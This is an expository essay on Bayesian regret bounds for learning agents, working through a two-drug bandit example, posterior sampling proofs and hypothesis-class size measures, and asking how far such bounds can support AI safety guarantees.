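# What Bayesian regret guarantees can and cannot say about the safety of learning agents

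## Regret, priors and the idea of a safety guarantee

Regret is the reward a learning agent loses because it starts out not knowing what kind of world it is in. Statisticians and computer scientists use it to evaluate algorithms that learn by acting, such as programs that choose which advertisement to show or which treatment to try next. A Bayesian regret bound is a theorem that limits the agent's average regret over a *prior*, which is a probability distribution over the worlds it might face. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, hope to base safety guarantees on such theorems. Others object that we may learn little from an average over possible worlds about the single world in which a powerful system will act.

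The disagreement is about what one kind of inequality implies. The inequality is easiest to see in a case small enough to work through by hand.

### A bandit with two arms

The multi-armed bandit is named after the slot machine. Each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know and can learn about only by pulling the arm. William Thompson studied the two-armed case in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, as Russo, Van Roy and colleagues recount in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017).

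Suppose 100 patients arrive one at a time. An old drug cures half of those who take it. A new drug cures either 90% or 10%, and the doctor cannot tell which without trying it. Most new drugs disappoint, so the doctor gives the good case a probability of 0.1 and the bad case 0.9. Each cure counts as a reward of 1. A doctor who knew the truth would use the new drug in the good case and cure 90 patients on average, or use the old drug in the bad case and cure 50. Regret is how many fewer patients the doctor who doesn't know the truth is expected to cure.

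| Rule | Regret if the new drug is good | Regret if it is bad | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug for everyone | 40 | 0 | 4.0 |
| New drug for everyone | 0 | 40 | 36.0 |
| New drug for three patients, then follow the majority result | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Best possible rule for this prior | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Under the rule in the bottom row, patients get the new drug until failures outnumber cures, and everyone after that gets the old drug. The switch comes slightly sooner near the end, when few patients are left to benefit from what more testing would show. If the new drug is good, this rule still leads to abandoning it about one time in nine, usually because the first patient failed to recover. This adds little to the average regret, since the prior makes the good case unlikely. A doctor who worried about the worst case would prefer the three-patient trial because its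 worst-case regret is about half as large, even though its average regret is more than twice as large.

### Definitions

The same quantities can be defined for agents that do much more than choose between drugs. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) defines them as follows. At each step $t$ the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. A *policy* $\pi$ maps everything that has happened so far to a probability for each possible action. An *environment* $\mu$ maps that history and the latest action to a probability for each possible observation and reward. The agent has a *hypothesis class* $\mathcal{M}$, which is the set of environments it considers possible, and a prior $w$ that gives each of them a weight.

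The *value* of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect there. Many analyses count later rewards for less, using a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V_\mu^\pi = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1} r_t\Big]$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and about the first 460 steps carry 99% of the total weight. What happens after step 1,000 has almost no effect on the value the agent is trying to maximize.

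Regret over $T$ steps compares undiscounted rewards:

$$R_T(\pi,\mu) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

The comparison policy $\pi'$ knows the environment but not how the dice will fall. It knows that the new drug cures 90% of patients, and it does not know which ones. *Bayesian regret* averages over the prior, and *worst-case regret* takes the largest value in the class:

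$$\text{BR}_T(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\,R_T(\pi,\mu) \qquad\qquad \text{WR}_T(\pi) = \max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} R_T(\pi,\mu)$$

In the table, the right-hand column is Bayesian regret, and the larger of the two middle entries is worst-case regret. Russo and Van Roy point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) that the two can differ greatly only when regret varies a lot from one environment to another. In their example where the two are equal, the unknown quantity is a direction in space, every direction is equally likely, and the problem looks the same from each of them, so a symmetric algorithm does equally well whichever direction is the true one. Few problems have this symmetry. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues caution in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) that a Bayesian analysis allows for hard environments in which the algorithm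 learns poorly.

Regret is *sublinear* if the average loss per step, $R_T/T$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. The three-patient trial's regret is not sublinear, because the trial reaches the wrong verdict 2.8% of the time and that verdict is never revised. This loses about 0.011 cures per patient indefinitely, or about 11,000 over a million patients. Making the trial's length grow with the logarithm of the number of patients, $T$, is enough to make regret sublinear.

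A typical theorem, proved by Russo and Van Roy, gives a Bayesian regret bound of order $\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|\,T\log T}$ over $T$ steps for problems with a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$. With two actions, and ignoring constants, the bound is about 30 over 100 steps and about 5,300 over a million steps, so the bound per step falls from 0.3 to 0.005. A bound of $T$ or more would be *vacuous*, since regret cannot exceed $T$ when rewards are between 0 and 1.

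### Acting on one guess or weighing them all

The two agents that matter most here both start from the prior and update it by Bayes' rule. After a history $h$, the *posterior* weight of an environment is proportional to its prior weight times the probability of $h$ under that environment. In the drug example, one cure with the new drug raises the probability of the good case from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second cure raises it to 0.9. If the drug instead fails on the first patient, the probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.012.

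In *posterior sampling*, a rule Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent draws one environment at random from the posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. For the first patient, the agent draws the good case with probability 0.1 and prescribes the new drug; otherwise it prescribes the old one. Results with the old drug give no information about the new one, so this probability stays at 0.1 until the agent first tries the new drug, on average with the tenth patient.

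The *Bayes-optimal policy* maximises expected reward over the whole prior at once:

$$\pi^{\text{Bayes}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[\text{total reward}]$$

The Bayes-optimal policy takes into account its uncertainty about which environment is true. It tries the new drug on the first patient because the expected benefit of the information outweighs the expected loss from the experiment, and because the same information would help fewer people if it came later. The reward of the fully informed policy does not depend on what the agent does, so maximising average reward over $T$ steps is the same as minimising Bayesian regret. A bound on the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling therefore also holds for the policy that is Bayes-optimal for those $T$ steps.

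Posterior sampling can do much worse than the Bayes-optimal agent. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) puts an agent on a grid with a goal hidden somewhere in a marked area. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the area systematically and, from its second attempt onwards, does as well as an agent that knew where the goal was. Posterior sampling picks one square, walks straight to it, then picks another, often retracing its steps, and needs six attempts. It never acts purely to gain information, because nothing is uncertain within each sampled environment. In a branching maze in *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020), the lack of such actions makes its shortfall grow exponentially with the depth of the maze.

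People use posterior sampling anyway because it takes much less computation than exact Bayes-optimal planning, which Zintgraf and colleagues describe as intractable for all but the smallest tasks. Posterior sampling only has to solve one ordinary planning problem at a time. It is a successful rule of thumb, and *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) points out that nobody derived it from dynamic programming, the standard method for computing optimal plans.

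Being Bayes-optimal does not guarantee sublinear regret, though. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with $n+1$ arms in which the first arm gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm gives 1, and the rest give 0. If an agent discounts the future steeply enough, its Bayes-optimal policy is to take the first arm forever. Over $n$ rounds it loses only $\varepsilon n$, while posterior sampling loses about $n/2$ searching for the best arm. With $n=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the losses are 1 and about 50. But posterior sampling eventually finds the best arm and stops losing reward, while the discounting agent keeps losing $\varepsilon$ per round. Their total losses are equal after about 5,000 rounds, and after that the discounting agent's is larger. Which agent has the better guarantee depends on how long the run lasts and how much the designer cares about its early part.

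### Why anyone reads a regret bound as a safety guarantee

None of this theory started out as safety research. The link comes chiefly from Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who in 2018 set out a programme for studying alignment with the tools of learning theory. Kosoy argues that a regret bound guarantees performance, measured by reward. If the reward is aligned, so that it is high when things go well for people and low when they go badly, then the bound also guarantees alignment to some extent.

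The argument would show little if the agent could observe the correct reward at every step. Kosoy had in mind settings where it cannot and has to learn what people want by watching them or handing control to them. A regret bound in such a setting covers mistakes about what people want as well as about physics.

Low regret can imply that disasters are rare. Suppose a disaster destroys at least $C$ units of reward that a well-informed agent would have kept. If the agent's expected loss in the actual world is at most $R$, it causes the disaster with probability at most roughly $R/C$, which is small when $R$ is much smaller than $C$.

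Kosoy's larger aim was a quantitative theory of risk. Humanity might get only one attempt at building a very powerful system safely, which would leave little chance to correct a bad theory by experiment. In the 2023 update, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes that a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, and compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. This seems the right way to read every theorem in this area. A regret bound replaces doubt about a long chain of heuristic steps with doubt about a list of stated assumptions, which is progress if the list is short and believable.

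### What a safety assurance has to deliver

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They propose a comparable standard for AI systems, such as a sound upper limit on the probability that a system violates a written safety specification. They regard testing alone as too weak a basis, because a million miles without incident don't show that a self-driving car will stay safe if other drivers start to behave differently around it. Their own guarantee holds only relative to a mathematical model of the world, and that model has to cover every effect that matters for safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws a similar comparison with jet engines and nuclear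 reactors, and concedes that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems.

Put as an inequality, the assurance concerns the actual environment $\mu^*$ and the agent's one run in it, including the period when it is still learning:

$$\Pr{}_{\mu^*}^{\pi}\big(\text{serious harm at any step up to } T\big) \le \delta$$

with $\delta$ small enough for the stakes. A Bayesian regret bound has the form

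$$\sum_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\mu)\,R_T(\pi,\mu) \le B(T)$$

where $B(T)$ is whatever ceiling the theorem provides. Getting from the regret bound to the assurance takes several steps.

The bound is an average over environments, so regret in the true environment $\mu^*$ can be much higher. A doctor who gives everyone the old drug has a Bayesian regret of 4, but if the new drug is good, 40 patients stay ill who would have recovered. Kosoy makes the same complaint about Bayes-optimal agents in general, arguing that they do well across a large ensemble of possible universes, but people observe only one, and it is unclear why the agent should do especially well in that one. A sensible prior helps, but not if $\mu^*$ is missing from the hypothesis class. For example, if the new drug cures 30% of patients, both of the doctor's hypotheses are false and the average does not cover the case.

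Regret also adds up losses of every size, whereas a safety guarantee is about large ones, so many small inefficiencies can produce the same total as a single disaster. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of research problems the UK's AI Security Institute wants solved, warns that an average-case regret bound still allows single errors, which is serious where one error could do large-scale harm.

Sublinear regret is a guarantee about long-run performance, so it permits any finite amount of damage at the beginning. That is tolerable if the agent can recover from its early mistakes. Proofs of sublinear regret usually assume that it can, because a *trap*, a mistake with permanent consequences, can cause losses forever.

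Low regret guards against a harm only if the reward accounts for it. In the drug example, a patient who stays ill and a patient whom the drug kills both count as 0. If the new drug cured 90% of patients and killed 5%, the rule with the lowest regret would prescribe it to everyone. Designers can penalize deaths more heavily in the reward if they think of it, but many modern systems learn their rewards from human judgments, which can also be wrong.

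Finally, the theorem describes an algorithm that keeps an exact posterior and computes optimal plans from it. Large trained systems do neither explicitly. AISI asks for guarantees that apply to agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware. It lists as an open question whether anyone can devise a simplicity-favouring prior that would make it feasible to compute both the Bayes-optimal plan and the Bayesian regret.

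## How a Bayesian regret bound is proved, and how it grows with the hypothesis class

Posterior sampling explores clumsily, but it is easy to analyse because it acts on a single random draw from the posterior. Most of the bounds below rely on this feature.

### One episode of posterior sampling

The proofs usually assume that the environment is a *Markov decision process*, meaning that its current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. For example, a warehouse robot that moves around a 10-by-10 grid and carries one of ten kinds of load has 1,000 states. In general there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, and the agent learns in $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. The environment resets after each episode, which undoes any damage the agent has done. The reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so total regret cannot exceed $HK$, and a bound of $HK$ or more is vacuous.

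*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) proved the first regret bound for posterior sampling in this setting. At the start of episode $k$, the agent draws an environment $\mu_k$ from its posterior and computes the best policy for it, $\pi_k$. It follows $\pi_k$ for all $H$ steps of the episode, then updates the posterior.

Write $V_\mu^\pi$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect from one episode in environment $\mu$, this time without discounting, and $V_\mu^{\max}$ for what the best policy can expect there. The regret of episode $k$ is

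$$\Delta_k = V_{\mu^*}^{\max} - V_{\mu^*}^{\pi_k}$$

The first term is the difficult one because it depends on the best policy for the true environment $\mu^*$, and the agent may never try that policy or see what it would have earned.

### Swapping regret for prediction error

Before episode $k$, the posterior describes what the data imply about $\mu^*$. The sampled environment $\mu_k$ is a draw from the same posterior. So, given the data, $\mu^*$ and $\mu_k$ have the same distribution, and any quantity $g$ that depends only on the environment has the same expected value for both:

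$$\mathbb{E}_k[g(\mu^*)] = \mathbb{E}_k[g(\mu_k)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_k$ is the expectation given everything observed before episode $k$. Now let $g$ be the best achievable reward. Since $\pi_k$ is the best policy for $\mu_k$,

$$\mathbb{E}_k[V_{\mu^*}^{\max}] = \mathbb{E}_k[V_{\mu_k}^{\max}] = \mathbb{E}_k[V_{\mu_k}^{\pi_k}]$$

and substituting this into the regret gives

$$\mathbb{E}_k[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}_k\big[V_{\mu_k}^{\pi_k} - V_{\mu^*}^{\pi_k}\big]$$

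The unknown best policy no longer appears in the expression. The remaining term is the reward predicted for $\pi_k$ under the sampled environment, minus the reward $\pi_k$ actually earns. Because the agent follows $\pi_k$, it gathers evidence about this difference.

We can check the identity on the first patient in the drug example, where the old drug cures 50% of patients and the new one cures either 90%, with probability 0.1, or 10%, with probability 0.9.

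| True case | Prior probability | Regret | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug is good | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| New drug is bad | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Average under the prior | | 0.072 | 0.072 |

If the new drug is good, posterior sampling prescribes the old one with probability 0.9 and gives up 0.4 cures each time it does. The old drug performs as predicted, so the prediction error is zero. If the new drug is bad, the agent prescribes it with probability 0.1. Each such prescription yields 0.4 fewer cures than the old drug would, and 0.8 fewer than predicted. Regret and prediction error are equal on average, although they differ in each case.

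The agreement depends on averaging with the right weights. Suppose half of all new drugs are good, but the doctor still uses a prior of 0.1. Regret on the first patient is then 0.20 and prediction error only 0.04, so a small prediction error no longer implies a small regret. Osband and colleagues state at the start of their lemma that the agent's prior must be the distribution from which the true environment is drawn. This requirement is much stronger than the notation suggests. Either the world really is a draw from the distribution the designer wrote down, or we have to accept a guarantee about worlds drawn that way.

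### Why the prediction errors run out

The gap between prediction and reality comes from errors at single steps. Let $r_\mu(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_\mu(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that state $s'$ comes next. Along the path $s_1,a_1,s_2,a_2,\dots$ that the agent takes in the true environment, each step contributes two errors:

$$e^{r}_h = r_{\mu_k}(s_h,a_h) - r_{\mu^*}(s_h,a_h)$$

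$$e^{P}_h = \sum_{s'}\big[P_{\mu_k}(s'\mid s_h,a_h) - P_{\mu^*}(s'\mid s_h,a_h)\big]\,V_{\mu_k,h+1}(s')$$

The first is an error about the immediate reward, and the second is an error about where the action leads, weighted by each destination's value in the sampled environment over the rest of the episode. The expected sum of these errors over the $H$ steps equals $V_{\mu_k}^{\pi_k} - V_{\mu^*}^{\pi_k}$ exactly. States that the agent doesn't visit add nothing to the sum, so the sampled environment can be badly wrong about a corner of the warehouse without affecting the prediction error, as long as the robot stays away from it.

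Errors at visited states shrink because every visit produces data. After $n$ visits to the same state and action, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the errors over $N$ visits add up to about $1/\sqrt{1} + 1/\sqrt{2} + \dots + 1/\sqrt{N}$, which is at most $2\sqrt{N}$. There are $SA$ pairs of a state and an action, and $HK$ steps in total. The total error over all pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly among them, and it is then about $\sqrt{SA\cdot HK}$.

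Two more factors turn this into the bound of Osband and colleagues. A wrong transition can spoil the rest of the episode, so each error may cost up to $H$. And their proof controls all $S$ next-state probabilities at once, which costs another $\sqrt{S}$. The result is

$$H\cdot\sqrt{S}\cdot\sqrt{SA\cdot HK} = S\sqrt{AH^3K}$$

up to constants and logarithms. It grows like $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

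To make the argument rigorous, the proof defines a *confidence set*, the set of environments that fit the data reasonably well. Standard statistics show that $\mu^*$ is almost always in this set. Given the data, the sampled environment has the same distribution as $\mu^*$, so it is in the set equally often. Two environments in the set can't disagree much about states the agent has visited many times.

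Older algorithms use such confidence sets to choose actions, by acting as if the most favourable environment in the set were the true one. Their performance therefore depends on how well their designers construct the sets. Posterior sampling uses the sets only in the proof of its regret bound. Russo and Van Roy point out that its regret therefore satisfies the bound from whichever sets give the tightest one, even if computing with those sets is infeasible.

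The bound in this proof depends on the number of separate entries the agent has to learn in the table of transition probabilities, not on the number of environments in the hypothesis class. It is finite even though there are infinitely many ways to fill in the table.

### A second proof, by counting information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, found a shorter proof for bandits, and one that keeps the prior in the final answer. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*. If the possible values of an unknown quantity $X$ have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, its entropy is

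$$\text{Ent}(X) = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

This is zero when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ answers are equally likely. The information that an observation carries about $X$ is how much we expect it to reduce the entropy. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

Let $A^*$ be the best action, which is unknown because the environment is. The *information ratio* in round $t$ is

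$$\Gamma_t = \frac{(\text{expected regret in round } t)^2}{\text{expected information gained about } A^* \text{ in round } t}$$

If this ratio never exceeds some number $\Gamma$, then a round with a large expected loss must also teach the agent a lot. Write $I_t$ for the information gained in round $t$. The expected regret in that round is $\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t}$, so

$$\text{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\Gamma_t I_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Gamma\cdot T\cdot \text{Ent}(A^*)}$$

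The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. For a fixed total of information, the total loss is largest when the agent learns the same amount in every round. The second inequality, which completes the proof, holds because an agent can't learn more about $A^*$ than there was to know at the start.

$T$ is the number of rounds. The entropy measures the agent's initial uncertainty about which action is best, which may be far less than its uncertainty about the environment. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the information ratio as roughly the regret incurred per bit of information the agent gains about the best action.

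The cost depends on how much one action reveals about the others. Russo and Van Roy show that for posterior sampling the ratio is at most:

- $|\mathcal{A}|/2$ in any bandit with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, including those where trying one action gives no information about the rest;
- $d/2$ when the expected reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the action, however many actions there are;
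- $1/2$ when the agent sees after each round what every action would have earned.

In the drug example there are two actions, so the ratio is at most 1. The entropy of the best action under a prior of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.325 nats. For 100 patients the bound is $\sqrt{1\times 0.325\times 100}$, or 5.7.

That number is more useful than it may seem, as applying the other published bounds on posterior sampling to the same example shows. One comes from Russo and Van Roy's earlier confidence-set analysis. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) removes the logarithm from that bound and proves a bound of $14\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$ for every prior. The paper also notes that for some prior, every algorithm has regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|T}$, so only the constant can be improved.

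| Bound on Bayesian regret | Value for 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Confidence sets, any prior | 312 |
| Bubeck and Liu, any prior | 198 |
| Information ratio, any prior | 8.3 |
| Information ratio, this prior | 5.7 |
| Information ratio, this prior, exact ratio for these cure rates | 3.4 |

The doctor can't lose more than 40 cures, so the top two bounds are vacuous. Never trying the new drug has a Bayesian regret of 4.0, so only the last bound shows that posterior sampling does better than that. (Its exact ratio, computed from the regret and information for every possible posterior, never exceeds 0.364.) The bound by Bubeck and Liu has the better growth rate, but its constant is so large that it becomes the smaller of the two only when there are more than about $10^{170}$ actions. Researchers in this area compete to improve growth rates, but the size of a bound for a particular system also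 depends on the constants.

An agent can aim to learn something less precise than the exact best action, which helps when the class is large and finding the exact truth takes a great deal of information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) replaces the exact truth with a "blurry" version that is good enough for choosing nearly optimal actions. For example, a robot that has to avoid skidding needs only a rough estimate of how slippery the floor is, because a more precise one would hardly change what it does.

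### The best possible rate, for any prior

The growth rate for bandits was settled in 2013, but for Markov decision processes, whether plain posterior sampling achieves the *minimax rate* remained open until September 2026. The minimax rate is the slowest growth in worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. When the rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next, it is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ up to logarithmic factors.

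Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that it does. For every prior and every number of episodes,

$$\text{BR}_K \;\le\; C\sqrt{SAH^3K\,\ell_K} \;+\; C\,S^2AH^2\,\ell_K$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\ell_K$ is a product of two logarithms. The prior can be any joint distribution over rewards and transitions. It may say, for example, that if one aisle of the warehouse is slippery then the others probably are too.

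Earlier analyses either had a worse rate or assumed there were no such connections. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) tightened the 2013 bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ by assuming that the rows of the transition table are independent and that each follows a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior for unknown probabilities. Moradipari and colleagues obtained another bound in 2023 by assuming independence and two further conditions on the prior. Goo and Hong compare the results as follows, leaving out logarithms.

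| Analysis | Rules may change within an episode | Prior | Bayesian regret | Excess over the minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | No | Any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy | No | Independent Dirichlet rows | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{H}$ |
| Moradipari and colleagues | Yes | Independent parts, extra conditions | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}+T_0$ | Up to $\sqrt{H}$ |
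| Goo and Hong | Yes | Any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | None |

In the third row, $\lambda$ is at most $H+1$ and $T_0$ accounts for a start-up phase. Both depend on the prior, and $T_0$ can be large. The second and fourth rows contain the same formula, but it is optimal only in the fourth. The second row covers environments whose rules stay the same throughout the episode, which are easier to learn and have a minimax rate of $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$.

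The number of episodes needed to reach a given average loss grows with the square of the bound, so an extra factor of $\sqrt{SH}$ in the bound multiplies that number by $SH$. With 1,000 states and 100 steps per episode, $SH$ is 100,000.

The hard part of the new proof is handling the interaction between the sampled transition model and the table of values, because the agent gets both from the same draw. If we use the observed frequencies of next states to estimate one average, such as the expected value of the next state under a fixed table of values, the accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states. But posterior sampling computes the table from the transition model it draws, so the table isn't fixed in advance. Guarding against every possible table at once adds the extra $\sqrt{S}$.

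Goo and Hong put the observed frequencies between the sampled and the true transition probabilities, which splits the error $e^P_h$ into three pieces:

- the sampled probabilities against the frequencies, weighted by the sampled environment's values;
- the frequencies against the true probabilities, weighted by the true environment's values;
- the frequencies against the true probabilities, weighted by the difference between the two tables of values.

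In the first two pieces, fixing the environment also fixes its table of values, so ordinary statistics are enough. Only the third piece needs the stronger guarantee, and that piece shrinks as the agent learns because the two tables of values become more alike. The extra regret from the stronger guarantee therefore appears in the second term of the theorem, $S^2AH^2$, which grows with $K$ only through logarithms.

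The proof removes the other factor, $\sqrt{H}$, by bounding the variance over a whole episode instead of at each step separately. The value of the remaining episode can vary by up to $H$ at any one step, but not independently at every step, because the total reward is at most $H$. The variances therefore sum to order $H^2$ over an episode, rather than $H^3$.

A matching lower bound shows that, for the worst prior, no algorithm can improve the leading term by more than logarithmic factors, although many priors are easier. The best known bound over all values of $K$ has no $S^2AH^2$ term, and Goo and Hong leave open whether a sharper analysis could remove it from theirs. The theorem also assumes that the agent samples exactly from its posterior and plans exactly, which takes a lot of computation for a general prior.

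### How many episodes a small problem takes

The warehouse robot has $S=1{,}000$, ten actions and episodes of 100 steps. With all constants and logarithms set to one, the theorem's leading term is $\sqrt{10^{10}K}$, or $10^5\sqrt{K}$, and the lower-order term is $10^{11}$. Dividing their sum by $K$ bounds the average loss per episode. An episode earns at most 100 units of reward, so a 1% loss is one unit.

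| Requirement | Episodes by the leading term | Episodes by the lower-order term |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss below 100, so that the bound isn't vacuous | $10^6$ | $10^9$ |
| Average loss below 1 | $10^{10}$ | $10^{11}$ |

With both terms included, the bound on average loss falls below 1% after about $1.4\times10^{11}$ episodes. This would take more than 400,000 years at one step per second, or about five months in a simulator that runs a million steps per second. For roughly the first billion episodes, the theorem does not rule out a robot that earns nothing.

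Setting the logarithms to one was generous. At $K=10^{11}$ they multiply the lower-order term by about 2,000 and the leading term by about 44.

A real robot may not need this long, because the bound is only an upper limit. Osband and colleagues found in simulations that posterior sampling clearly outperformed an older algorithm with a similar bound. The $10^{11}$ may be an artefact of the proof, but the $10^{10}$ is harder to dismiss because the lower bound has the same form. For some prior, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as $SAH^3$. To reduce that number, we have to tell the agent something about its environment.

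If the robot knows that the rules are the same at every step of the episode, it can pool what it learns at different steps. Goo and Hong prove a separate bound for this case, which reduces the number of episodes required to about $10^8$ when calculated from the leading term and about $10^9$ when calculated from the largest of the other terms.

They also analyze *linear mixtures*, where the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions and the agent has to learn only $d$ weights for each step. The bound is $d\sqrt{H^3K}$ up to logarithms, which doesn't depend on the number of states. With ten weights, the average loss falls below 1% after about $10^8$ episodes, however many states there are. But someone has to supply the right functions, and the result also assumes the rewards are known.

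### What makes a class large

Russo and Van Roy call the hypothesis class *hard knowledge* and the prior *soft knowledge*. Almost all regret bounds before theirs depended only on the class. Several measures of the class's size exist, and they can give very different values.

The simplest measure of a hypothesis class's size is the number of hypotheses, but this can matter very little to the bound. Suppose the doctor thinks the new drug could have any cure rate from 0 to 100%, instead of just 90% or 10%. The class grows from two hypotheses to infinitely many, but the information-ratio bound for 100 patients rises only from 5.7 to at most 8.3, because there are still only two drugs to choose between.

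A very small class can make learning much easier, though. Suppose the doctor knows that one of two drugs cures 90% of patients and the other 50%, but not which is which. Bubeck and Liu show that with this kind of knowledge, a version of posterior sampling has a total regret of at most $\Delta + 578/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two averages. Here that is about 1,445 lost cures. The constant is again large, but the bound doesn't grow with the number of patients.

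A combination lock is the other extreme. One of $n$ combinations gives a reward of 1, the rest give 0, and a wrong guess rules out only that combination. If all combinations are equally likely, even the best strategy fails $(n-1)/2$ times on average. The entropy is only $\log n$, which for 1,000 combinations is 6.9 nats, or about ten bits. The agent needs very little information, but it incurs a lot of regret for each bit it learns.

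Goo and Hong use a similar problem to show why entropy can't measure difficulty alone. The agent starts each episode in one of $A$ rooms, chosen at random, and in each room one of $A$ actions earns a reward. They compare a prior under which the same unknown action works in every room with one under which each room has its own answer, which is equally likely to be either of two actions. For 1,000 rooms the figures are:

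| Prior | Entropy (nats) | Information ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer everywhere, 1,000 candidates | 6.9 | 126 | 870 |
| Separate answer in each room, two candidates | 693 | 0.36 | 250 |

The problem whose prior has a hundred times the entropy has the lower regret bound, because one try is enough to resolve the uncertainty about each room. Combining the largest entropy with the largest ratio for a guarantee that covers both priors would give a bound about ten times too high.

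The *eluder dimension*, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in their earlier paper, measures how long an environment can remain hard for the agent to predict. Given a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, a new action is *independent* of the earlier ones if two hypotheses in the class can agree about all the earlier actions, to within $\varepsilon$ in total, and still differ by more than $\varepsilon$ about the new one. What the agent has seen may then not be enough to predict what the new action will do. The eluder dimension is essentially the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each is independent of those before it.

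For the lock it is roughly $n$, since each wrong guess leaves the other combinations as uncertain as ever. For rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ features it is about $d$, up to a logarithm, because after $d$ well-chosen trials the agent can predict the rest. For a finite class, the resulting regret bound is of order

$$\sqrt{(\text{eluder dimension})\times\log(\text{number of hypotheses})\times T}$$

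The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure of a hypothesis class in supervised learning, does not reflect how hard the lock is to open. It is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible way, which is 1 for the lock. A learner given labelled examples chosen by someone else does well by answering "wrong combination" almost every time, but an agent that has to open the lock gets no reward for predicting its failures.

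Environments with continuous states need a similar measure. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. Its regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{\gamma_T T}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps and $\gamma_T$ is the information the agent expects to gain about the environment. Related bounds use the maximum information any $T$ observations could provide, which is equivalent to the eluder dimension for a large family of such function classes.

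If the state can be any point in an unbounded space, the agent could keep visiting states so far apart that observing one gives it no information about the others. The maximum information is then $\frac{T}{2}\log(1+1/\sigma^2)$ for the usual priors, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. This grows in proportion to $T$, so any regret bound that uses it in place of $\gamma_T$ does too, which makes the bound vacuous. Flynn and colleagues avoid this by proving that the states the agent actually visits almost certainly lie within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with time.

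### Broad classes and narrow ones

For a general-purpose agent, researchers often prefer to measure hypotheses by *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the environment. A simplicity prior gives an environment of length $\ell$ a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$. This approach is attractive because the class can include almost any environment we could write down, and we don't have to decide in advance what the features or states are.

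But a short description doesn't make an environment easy to learn by acting. A lock with $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) possible combinations can be specified, along with its correct combination, by a short program plus 40 bits. If all combinations are equally likely, an agent that makes a billion attempts has less than a 0.1% chance of opening the lock, so its regret is more than 99.9% of the maximum. Every algorithm does this badly, so no proof can establish a much lower regret. An 80-bit combination would still take up less than a line of text, but no agent that has to try combinations one by one could realistically find it.

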